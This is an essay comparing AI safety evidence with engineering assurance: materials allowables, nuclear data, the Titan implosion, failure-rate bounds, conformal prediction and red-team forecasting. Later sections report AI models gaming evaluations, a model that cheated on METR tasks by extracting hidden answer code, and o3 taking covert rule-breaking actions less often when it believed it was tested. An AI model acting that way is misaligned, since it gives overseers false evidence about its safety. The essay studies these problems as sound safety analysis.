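Neural networks most resemble materials in their bulk properties. A language model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as model size, training data and computing power increase. Training also follows bulk laws, and Simon and colleagues describe one for the sharpness of the loss, which is its greatest curvature in any direction as the weights change. In a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. When real networks train on all their data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, or 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, and stays there.

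Separately trained networks also tend to develop similar internal structures. Image generators with different architectures have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve. If this held reliably, evidence about one network could support claims about another, much as tests on samples of a steel support claims about other bars of the same grade. But Simon and colleagues caution that this apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity, and that nobody knows how widely it holds.

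The strongest confirmed prediction from this year's theoretical work concerns average loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated how fast loss falls with more training text, using two properties of the text itself. The correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor as n^(−γ). A model trained on P tokens can learn a correlation only if it stands out from sampling noise, which shrinks as P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest range the model can use, n* = P^(1/(2β)). Putting this range into the formula for uncertainty gives

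excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. These give a predicted exponent of 0.185, which means that ten times as much text should cut the excess loss by about 35 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the measured curves within the uncertainties over most of the range tested. The theory was not adjusted to fit those curves, although estimating γ did require trained models.

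The experiments used small models that could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas leading models can take in more than 100,000. The explanation may also not be general. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on random walks through networks of points and found similar scaling even when the correlations in the data followed no power law.

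Even a perfect theory of average loss would not support most safety claims. Suppose a model's loss is 2 on ordinary prompts and 12 on one prompt in a million. The rare prompt raises the average by 0.00001, far too little to see on a scaling curve. A harmful answer may not even have a high loss, because it can be fluent and typical of human writing. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned nearly all of its task, when the measure a developer would normally watch had almost stopped changing. Fracture in metals doesn't show up in averages either, but materials engineers know to look for cracks.

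Simon and colleagues say they aim for accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case bounds, and they place a model's personality and goals at the level of description furthest from their theory. Such a theory would not provide the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. Without that understanding, they argue, developers must fall back on methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), which "deliver very low confidence".

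Theory can sometimes predict a trained network's individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied networks that generate images by gradually removing noise. They assumed that a network works on small patches and treats every part of the image alike, which implies that it builds new images as mosaics of patches from its training images. After they calibrated one setting, their formula predicted the individual images that trained networks produced with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). Those networks used only convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. For networks that also used attention, which lets distant parts of an input affect each other, the median r² was only about 0.77 on one standard set of small images. Attention is a core component of the transformers behind today's language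 models.

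## Design values for materials from coupon tests

Materials engineers cannot calculate an alloy's strength from theory accurately enough to design an aircraft, so they measure it. They cut small standard pieces called coupons from the metal, pull them apart in a testing machine and record the stress at which each one yields or breaks. Results vary from coupon to coupon, but the designer needs a single number. That number is the design allowable, a strength that at least a stated fraction of the material exceeds, with a stated level of confidence.

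US regulations set the fraction of material that must be stronger than the design value according to what happens if a part breaks. The fraction is 99 per cent if the failure of one member would make the structure fail, and 90 per cent if other members would take up the load, both with 95 per cent confidence. Tomblin, Ng and Raju (2001), in *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems*, quote these rules and an exception for light aircraft, which allows a designer to use a higher value after testing a specimen of every item before use.

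### From specification to handbook

Aircraft designers take most of their metal strengths from the MMPDS handbook, which the research organisation Battelle compiles. According to Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024), the handbook has 2,700 pages and covers more than 400 material specifications. Designers can use their own data instead, but only if they submit enough for the FAA to verify their values.

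*Inclusion of a New Alloy in the Metallic Materials Properties Development* (Rubadue, 2015) describes how an alloy gets into the handbook. The alloy first needs a public specification. A standards committee assesses whether the material and its production process are mature, and at least two aerospace users must support the proposal. The producer then tests coupons and sends the results to Battelle, which keeps the raw data confidential and calculates the allowables. Industry and government representatives review the analysis at one of their twice-yearly meetings, and the approved values appear in the next annual edition.

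The process has to be stable because the statistics describe only metal made in the same way as the coupons. The handbook therefore requires at least 100 tensile tests, from ten heats and ten lots. A heat is the metal from one melt, and a lot is a quantity that the mill processes together. Suppose strength has a standard deviation of 15 megapascals (MPa), and half of the variance comes from differences between heats. The average of 100 coupons spread evenly over ten heats will typically be within about 3.5 MPa of the true average. If all 100 coupons come from one heat, the typical error is 10.7 MPa, and the test results don't reveal it because the coupons have similar strengths. Ten heats from one mill may still not represent other mills. *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (Rubadue, 2015) describes the variation between producers as often significant.

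The handbook requires fewer tests for compression, shear and bearing strength (resistance to crushing by a bolt or rivet). The producer pairs each of at least 20 such tests with a tensile test on metal from a nearby spot. Analysts calculate the ratio of the measured strength to the tensile strength, reduce it to allow for scatter, and multiply the tensile allowable by the result.

### Calculating the bound

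The simplest tolerance bound is the lowest test result, and it requires no assumption about how strengths are distributed. Let x be the strength that exactly a fraction p of the material exceeds. The lowest of n independent results is above x only if all n coupons are, which has probability pⁿ. The confidence that the lowest result is a valid bound is therefore 1 − pⁿ. Setting this equal to the required confidence C gives

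n = ln(1 − C) / ln(p),

rounded up. For 90 per cent of the material with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 28.4, so the producer needs 29 tests. For 95 per cent of the material it gives 59, a number that reactor analysts also use when deciding how many times to run a simulation code. For 99 per cent, it gives 299.

With only 100 tests, there is just a 63 per cent chance that 99 per cent of the material exceeds the lowest result. To do better, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution. Suppose strengths follow a normal distribution, and 100 coupons have a mean of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 15 MPa. If these were the exact values for all the metal, 99 per cent of it would exceed 500 − 2.326 × 15, or about 465 MPa. But they are estimates, so the analyst replaces 2.326 with a larger factor:

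k = t₀.₉₅(n − 1, 2.326√n) / √n.

Here t₀.₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 2.326√n. If engineers repeated the test programme many times, the mean minus k standard deviations would be a valid bound 95 per cent of the time. For 100 tests, k is about 2.68, and the bound is 460 MPa. For a bound that 90 per cent of the material exceeds, 1.282 replaces 2.326, k is about 1.53, and the bound is 477 MPa. With only 30 tests, the 99 per cent bound would drop to 454 MPa, so producers have a reason to test more.

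Rubadue warns that the properties of real materials are not normally distributed. For samples of at least 100 tests, the minimum for estimating skewness adequately, Battelle fits a distribution that can be skewed (the three-parameter Weibull or the Pearson type III). If neither fits, the producer needs 299 tests.

The handbook calls the 99 per cent bound T99 and the 90 per cent bound T90, both with 95 per cent confidence. It uses them to define five kinds of allowable:

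| Basis | Definition | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| A | The lower of T99 and the specification minimum | Conventional metals |
| B | T90 | Conventional metals |
| C | The lower of T99 and the specification minimum | Process-intensive metals, such as 3D-printed alloys |
| D | T90 | Process-intensive metals |
| S | T99 from data that do not meet the A- or C-basis requirements for sample size or fit | Both |

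In 2015 Rubadue still defined the S-basis value as the specification minimum or a value based on it, and reported that recent S-basis values were based on at least 30 tests. The specification minimum limits the A-basis value because a mill may deliver any metal that meets the specification. If the minimum in the example is 450 MPa, the A-basis value is also 450 MPa, even though T99 is 460 MPa.

Up to one piece in a hundred may be weaker than a valid A-basis value, far more than the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures of an airliner. Extending the normal curve to one piece in a billion would give about 410 MPa, but testing 100 coupons cannot show whether strengths follow the curve that far out. Designers get most of the remaining protection by making the structure strong enough to survive 1.5 times the highest load they expect in service.

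### Nuclear data

A lower bound is useful for strength because weaker material is almost always worse. For nuclear data, the safe direction of error depends on the application. A cross section, for example, expresses how likely a neutron of a given energy is to react with a nucleus. Overestimating the fission cross section of uranium-235 is cautious when designing a fuel store, where the aim is to rule out a chain reaction, but optimistic when estimating how long a reactor's fuel will last.

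Nuclear data libraries therefore give a best value and, where possible, its uncertainty. Specialists compile the main US library, ENDF/B, by comparing a large body of measurements and reconciling them into a consistent set. The uncertainties come as covariances, which describe both how large the errors may be and which errors tend to occur together. An analyst can estimate the variance of a calculated result R as

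var(R) ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ SᵢSⱼCᵢⱼ,

where Sᵢ is the percentage change in R when data value i changes by 1 per cent, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between values i and j. If R depends on two cross sections, each with S = 1 and an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty in R is 2 per cent if their errors always match and 1.4 per cent if they are unrelated. If the errors always cancel, it is zero.

Many entries in the ENDF/B nuclear data library have lacked uncertainties. For *Overview of Nuclear Data Uncertainty in Scale* (2018), a report for the US nuclear regulator, analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory filled the gaps with supplementary data. They then calculated how the uncertainties would affect predictions for a fuel rod from the Calvert Cliffs reactor. The same library gave much more precise predictions for some quantities than for others. The 95 per cent range was less than 0.5 per cent wide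 for the rod's share of the power, but up to 50 per cent wide for the amounts of some nuclides in the used fuel.

The uncertainties can also contain mistakes. *ENDF/B-VIII.1* (2025) reports that evaluators updated the values for three chromium isotopes but kept the old covariances, including some for a reaction that the new files no longer covered. For that release, the library's managers asked for draft covariances about half a year earlier than before, to allow more time for checks.

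### Composites and the second factory

A metal plate arrives at an aircraft factory with most of its strength already determined, but the factory makes carbon-fibre composite as it makes the part. Workers stack sheets of fibre pre-impregnated with resin and cure the stack with heat. Mistakes in stacking or curing change the strength, even if the sheets were perfect.

The National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP), at Wichita State University, oversees shared test programmes for composite materials. The industry's handbook requires at least 18 coupons from three batches for a composite B-basis value. *Syensqo (Formerly Solvay) EP2190 IMS65 Unitape Gr 145 RC 35% Material Allowables* (Chavez-Salas, 2025) analyses one carbon-fibre tape for NCAMP. In one set of tests, the laboratory pulled 18 moist coupons along the fibres at 107 °C. Their mean strength was 2,495 MPa, with a standard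 deviation of 102 MPa. For 18 coupons, the B-basis value is the mean minus 1.97 standard deviations, or 2,294 MPa.

NCAMP recommends 2,197 MPa instead. Manufacturers usually make the qualification material within two or three weeks, sometimes with ingredients from the same production batches, so the coupons vary less than later production will. To allow for this, analysts raise the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the measured value is below 4 per cent, they use 6 per cent. If it is between 4 and 8 per cent, they halve it and add 4 percentage points, which here raised it from 4.08 to 6.04 per cent. Once manufacturers have tested roughly 8 to 15 production batches, users can use the measured scatter without this adjustment.

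The laboratory tested 24 coupons from four batches in tension along the fibres at room temperature. The results failed a statistical test of whether the batches could have come from one population. The analyst must therefore treat differences between batches as a separate source of scatter, and that method requires five batches for a valid B-basis value. As a result, NCAMP recommends no value for this basic property, although the coupons had a mean strength of 2,969 MPa. For tension across the fibres at −55 °C, the laboratory tested 13 coupons from two batches. The weakest broke at 43 MPa, but the estimated B-basis value was zero because two differing batches provide little basis for predicting the strength of another.

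A second factory can use NCAMP's values without repeating the whole programme if it shows equivalency, which means reproducing the original properties. It makes its own panels, breaks a smaller number of coupons and compares the results statistically with the original data. The comparison fails if the mean strength or the lowest strength result is too low, or if the mean stiffness is too far above or below the original. The aircraft manufacturer and the regulator must agree that the test plan is adequate for the project.

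Manufacturers use similar tests to check incoming material. For tension along the fibres at room temperature, five coupons from a new batch must average at least 2,752 MPa, and none may break below 2,388 MPa. A good batch fails these limits about 1 per cent of the time. A batch whose true mean had fallen by 5 per cent would fail only about one time in five, if its scatter matched the value used to set the limits.

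Printed metals raise the same problem. The FAA's draft policy *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* warns that the strength of printed metal can differ even between two machines of the same model. Users of C- and D-basis values will therefore need to show that their own process produces equivalent material, whereas the FAA accepts A- and B-basis values without further evidence. The 2024 edition of the handbook added a volume for C- and D-basis values, but that volume did not yet contain any.

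### What an allowable leaves out

An allowable describes the material that the coupons represent, but production can drift away from that material if, for example, a supplier changes a resin ingredient or a furnace starts to run hot. NCAMP tells aircraft companies to assume that its data do not apply to material bought outside its specification, and it recommends regular tests and supplier audits even for material bought within it. Test panels may also differ from real parts before any drift occurs. Tomblin and colleagues want factories to make both the same way as far as practical, but they allow test panels to be kept flat with pressing plates that may be impractical for real parts.

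Holes and harsh environments can lower a design value far more than scatter does. For a laminate of the same tape with fibres running in several directions, Chavez-Salas reports a mean tensile strength at room temperature of 931 MPa without a hole and 515 MPa with one. In compression, a hole reduced the mean from 604 to 332 MPa. When coupons with a hole were also moist and at 121 °C, the mean compressive strength was 223 MPa. The B-basis value was 196 MPa, less than a third of the room-temperature mean for coupons without a hole.

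The FAA's draft distinguishes a material allowable, which describes the bulk material, from a design value, which describes the finished part. Designers derive the design value from the allowable by adjusting for holes, surface finish, temperature, moisture and fluids, using tests on larger articles where necessary. Joints need separate tests, and the metals handbook lists allowables for each of more than 100 combinations of fastener and material. These static tests do not show how long a part will last under repeated loading.

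### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded while diving to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its pressure hull was a thick carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium rings glued to the ends. At the depth of the wreck, 3,880 metres, the water pressure is about 38 MPa. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, OceanGate, which designed, built and operated Titan, had retired an earlier carbon-fibre hull in 2019 after finding a crack in it. OceanGate built the replacement in 2020.

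The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concluded that the probable cause was an inadequate engineering process, which failed to establish the hull's actual strength and durability. It judged that both were probably much lower than OceanGate's targets. An NTSB engineer testified that the carbon fibre contained wrinkles, porosity and voids (Fortune, 2024). The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) criticised OceanGate for not following Boeing's manufacturing and testing specifications, and for not understanding the carbon fibre or the glued joint well enough to use them in the deep sea.

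The hull's strength depended on how OceanGate wound, cured and glued it, so published allowables for the same fibre and resin would not have been enough. The company would have had to test material made in the same way, from enough batches to measure the scatter, as well as the joint and the effects of repeated dives. The NTSB found that, without adequate testing, OceanGate did not know how changes in storage and towing might affect the hull.

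Titan's hull probably delaminated, meaning that its layers came apart, at the end of dive 80 in July 2022, when sensors recorded a loud noise. OceanGate kept using it, and the NTSB found that it suffered further damage after dive 82. On dive 88 the weakened hull buckled. According to The Maritime Executive, the Coast Guard concluded that either the glued joint at the forward dome or the carbon fibre near the forward end probably failed first. OceanGate had fitted the hull with strain gauges and acoustic sensors to warn of damage, but the NTSB found that the company misread their data and did not realise it should have taken Titan out of service immediately after dive 80.

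## Bounding a neural network's failure rate from test samples

The formula used to set a metal producer's sample at 299 coupons also applies to a network's answers. If testers draw 299 prompts at random from the network's intended uses and it handles all of them acceptably, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such prompts. A rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. In general, n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million failure-free tests.

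The testers can support the 1 per cent claim with one failure in 473 tests, but only if they decide in advance to run all 473. If they stop at 299 after a clean run and continue to 473 after a single failure, they have only about 92 per cent confidence.

Running three million tests on a chatbot is feasible. But a popular model answers billions of queries a day, and a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 failures per billion queries.

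Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates, one twice the other. If a model complies with none of the 520 harmful requests in the public AdvBench set, the odds that its harm rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent fall by a factor of only 1.3. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur, who works for a security company's research lab, concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

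### What the bound assumes

These calculations treat the tests as independent random draws from a defined population of uses. A coupon represents metal made to a specification, but no specification defines what people will ask a general-purpose language model. Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of medical questions and on nothing else. If one test prompt in 1,000 is medical, its expected failure rate in testing is 0.005 per cent. In a hospital, where perhaps one prompt in ten is medical, the expected rate is 0.5 per cent, 100 times higher. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of severe behaviour under explicitly defined sets of prompts and found that it varied substantially between sets.

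A well-chosen sample can also go out of date. The tests and the future uses must be exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source, so their order carries no information. Last year's conversations are not exchangeable with next year's if users have since started giving the model whole projects instead of single questions.

The bound also depends on scoring each test correctly. It is easy to tell whether a coupon broke in a tensile machine, but the judge of an open-ended answer is often another language model, which can miss failures. If the judge detects 80 per cent of failures, 299 clean results show only that the true rate is below 1.25 per cent, modestly weaker than the 1 per cent bound that perfect scoring would give. If it always misses some kind of failure, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose, extra tests will not reveal it.

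Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that passes once may fail the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, matched the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt in 92.5 per cent of cases. One answer per prompt is a fair way to estimate the average failure rate, but poor evidence that any particular prompt is safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful responses at every randomness setting it tried, and recommends against relying on three or fewer samples.

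The bound also applies only to the weights that were tested, running with the same instructions and settings as in the tests. Developers who find a failure usually want to retrain the network, and narrow fine-tuning can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Strictly, none of the earlier tests count towards a bound on the retrained network's failure rate.

Finally, random sampling assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in ten billion prompts can become common the day after someone posts it online. Testers can respond by attacking the network themselves, and a failed attack can be strong evidence of safety. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Achieving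 the same reduction with randomly sampled prompts would take about 4,400 harmless results, if the unsafe model's harm rate were 0.1 per cent and the safe one's were 0.05 per cent. But if the campaign would also succeed against 90 per cent of safe models, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and estimating real ones would require a set of models already known to be safe or unsafe.

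### Heats and lots

Copies of a network are identical, so they don't vary as bars of steel do. But test results can be correlated within groups of prompts. Ten rewordings of one request tend to pass or fail together, like ten coupons from one heat of steel. In the extreme case where rewordings always give the same result, 300 prompts made from 30 requests amount to only 30 tests, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

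Published results often mix up these levels. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, so neither gives a number of independent tests. A rate of 0 per cent reported without the number of tests is worse, because it could mean no failures in 20 tests, or four in 1,000 rounded down.

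The metals handbook can require ten heats because metallurgists know that metal from the same heat has the same chemistry. A similar rule for prompts might require a minimum number of topics, languages and writers, but nobody knows in advance which prompts share a cause of failure.

A claim about a training method, rather than one finished network, has to be tested on several training runs, just as a claim about an alloy has to be tested on several heats, or batches of metal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B twice with the same recipe and only one run produced misalignment, so a single run is clearly too few. Training a leading model ten times would probably cost more than any developer would pay.

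### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of test results into an error range for each new prediction. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a review written for physicists, set out the simplest version in five steps. Take a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead:

1. The developers set aside part of their labelled data, say 99 examples, for calibration.
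2. They train the network on the rest.
3. They choose a score for how wrong a prediction is. Here it is the error in metres, ignoring its sign.
4. They score the network on the N calibration examples and sort the scores. If they will tolerate a fraction δ of misses, they take the score with rank (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For 5 per cent of misses, that is the 95th smallest of the 99. Suppose it is 1.8 metres.
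5. For every new image, they report the network's estimate plus or minus 1.8 metres.

If a new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the true distance lies within the reported range. This guarantee holds for any network, but the range is wide if the network is inaccurate.

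This guarantee is an average over all inputs. If nine images in ten come from daytime driving, the ranges could be right every time by day and only half the time at night, and they would still be right 95 per cent of the time overall. Haußmann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 95 per cent for every input without assumptions about the data.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the actual coverage is typically about two percentage points above or below 95 per cent. A tolerance bound accounts for this variation with a separate confidence level. If the developers had set the range using the largest error from 59 examples, they could be 95 per cent confident that it covers at least 95 per cent of future cases. Rare failures require as much data here as before, since a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration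 examples.

Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, warn against calculating uncertainty for one thing and using it to support claims about another. Their examples come from science, but engineers could make the same mistake in a safety case. The 95 per cent refers to how often the range contains the true distance. It doesn't measure how often the car brakes in time, or how far off the range is when it misses.

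Conformal prediction is least useful outside the tested range, where engineers most need help. Haußmann and colleagues trained models on data from a limited interval of a simple curve, then tested them on points inside and outside it. They compared conformal prediction with three methods that produce their own uncertainty estimates: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another. All four methods covered the true values about as often as they should inside the interval, but none did when the test included points outside it.

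Outside the conditions covered by the data, any method's predictions and error ranges depend on its built-in assumptions, which no calibration example can check. In the distance example, the error range stays at 1.8 metres in thick fog even if the developers calibrated it only in sunshine. An engineer extrapolating a reactor model also relies on assumptions, but every other machine provides independent evidence for one of them, conservation of energy.

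### Forecasting failures rarer than any test

Testers could avoid running millions of prompts if they could measure how close a network came to failing on the prompts it passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour each time it is run. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for a poison.

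They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the fraction S of prompts that score above ψ follows

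ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

at high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to rarer prompts.

On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by a constant factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent's size shrinks from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 prompts, shrink it to 4 × ⅔ × ⅔, or about 1.78, so the forecast chance for the worst prompt is about one in 60.

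Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested the method on these prompts. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

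The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, equivalent to predicting failures over a billion uses from a million-prompt evaluation. But the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same generator, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that forecasts from 30 per cent of a set of harmful queries were reliable for the other 70 per cent. This test was easy because the set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so a random split almost always puts some paraphrases of a query in both parts.

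In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the Jones method to real chatbot users' messages that the dataset's compilers had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the highest probability among 2,050 further prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250.

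In their analysis, this can happen when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the evaluation, because the line then describes only the other kinds, however well it fits them. Jones and colleagues may have seen fewer underestimates because real messages are more varied than the output of one generator. The forecast is also too low if the tail is heavier than the assumed shape, and a modest sample can't establish the tail's shape. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured the toxicity of a small model's answers with and without added noise. With 2,000 prompts, the noise seemed to make the tail much heavier, and the fitted curves passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was a thirtieth as large. After Zhou corrected for a distortion in the toxicity scale, the tails of all four models in the study were close to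 the Gumbel shape or lighter, which gives some support to Jones and colleagues' assumption.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. They instructed a small model to keep a password secret and fine-tuned it to reduce the forecast error, which cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Materials engineers make a similar choice when they pay for an alloy with consistent properties. But the objective needs a safeguard, because training for accurate forecasts without one reduced the error while raising the highest chance of leaking a password from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

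Testers can also oversample prompts they suspect are more likely to cause failures, then weight the results to correct for it. If they run a suspect group of prompts 100 times as often as it occurs in use, they count each failure there as one-hundredth of a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates failure rates near one in 100,000 this way. An ordinary test would need 300,000 runs without a failure to support a rate that low. Oversampling works only if the pool already contains some failure-prone prompts.

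### Benchmarks as reference data

An engineer can put a steel's yield strength from a materials handbook into a formula and calculate whether a new bracket will hold. Developers publish large tables of benchmark scores for their networks, but no comparable formula converts a score on school mathematics into the chance of a wrong dose in a hospital. Problems from a public benchmark can also end up in a network's training data, which can inflate its score.

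Errors in a test's answer key matter more as networks improve. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* cites a failure rate of around 0.1 per cent for leading models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after researchers had corrected its answer key. At that rate, an answer key with one error in every 500 answers would cause more apparent failures than the models' own mistakes.

The rules for scoring can matter even more, as METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced Sol as the company's new flagship model. METR measures a time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated those attempts:

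| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, and METR's task suite was already unreliable at the upper end. A materials laboratory would have a similar problem if some test specimens slipped out of the grips, but it could tighten the grips and test again. METR can fix known loopholes, but a more capable model may find others.

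### Networks that recognise a test

Unlike a steel coupon, a language model sometimes recognises a test and changes its behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that they had tried to train OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied this belief experimentally, the model took fewer covert actions when it believed it was being tested than when it did not. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model getting better at spotting tests.

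Sol also showed "substantial situational awareness" in METR's evaluation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A later model with fewer visible faults might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers don't get in a normal pre-release evaluation.

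Awareness of this kind undermines the failure-rate bound. If a network recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves perfectly in those, 29,900 clean results provide only as much evidence as 299 unrecognised tests. If it recognises every test, running more makes no difference. Kaur similarly concludes from information theory that when a model follows a single strategy for everything it classifies as a test, combining many kinds of test cannot reveal more than that strategy allows.

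Conventional engineering has had this problem with products that contain software. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads, and the European Union later made road tests part of vehicle approval. Unlike Volkswagen's software, a neural network can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

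The closest equivalent of a road test is to score a random sample of a network's real conversations, which contain nothing artificial that it could recognise as a test. These results are available only after release, so they can justify extending a limited deployment, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's bootstrapping, but the first release needs other evidence.

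## Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of simulation codes

To make predictions from measured strengths and cross sections, an engineer has to put them into a calculation, which for complicated systems is usually a simulation. Suppose a simulation gives a peak temperature of 994 K for a turbine blade that sits in hot gas and is cooled by air flowing through internal channels. Before using this number to support a safety case, the engineer has to show how far it could be from the real blade's peak temperature, and why.

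### From a physical system to a number

Schwer (2006), in *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation*, describes three models that lie between a physical system and a computed result. He chaired the committee that wrote the guide for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The conceptual model is a set of assumptions about what matters, for example that the gas flow is steady and that radiation is negligible. The mathematical model expresses those assumptions as equations, such as the equation for heat conduction in metal. The computational model divides the blade into a mesh of small cells, or elements, and replaces the equations with approximate ones that a computer can solve. Each step lets in a different kind of error:

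| Step | Error that enters | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system in equations | Missing or oversimplified physics | Validation |
| Choose the inputs | Uncertain material data, loads and surroundings | Uncertainty quantification |
| Write the code | Programming mistakes and faulty algorithms | Code verification |
| Divide the system into a mesh | Discretisation error, from using cells of finite size | Solution verification |
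| Run the code | Rounding, and iterations that stop too early | Solution verification |
| Read off the result | Taking a value at the wrong place or in the wrong way | Hand calculation and independent review |

Modelling and numerical errors can cancel. If ignoring radiation makes the predicted blade temperature 40 K too low and a coarse mesh makes it 40 K too high, the prediction will match the experiment, and refining the mesh will make it worse. ASME's guide therefore puts verification before validation.

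### Manufactured solutions

Testers can verify a code by running it on a problem with a known answer. But exact solutions exist mainly for simple shapes and constant properties, so they leave much of a large code untested. Testers can get round this with the method of manufactured solutions, in which they make up an answer and then work out which problem it solves.

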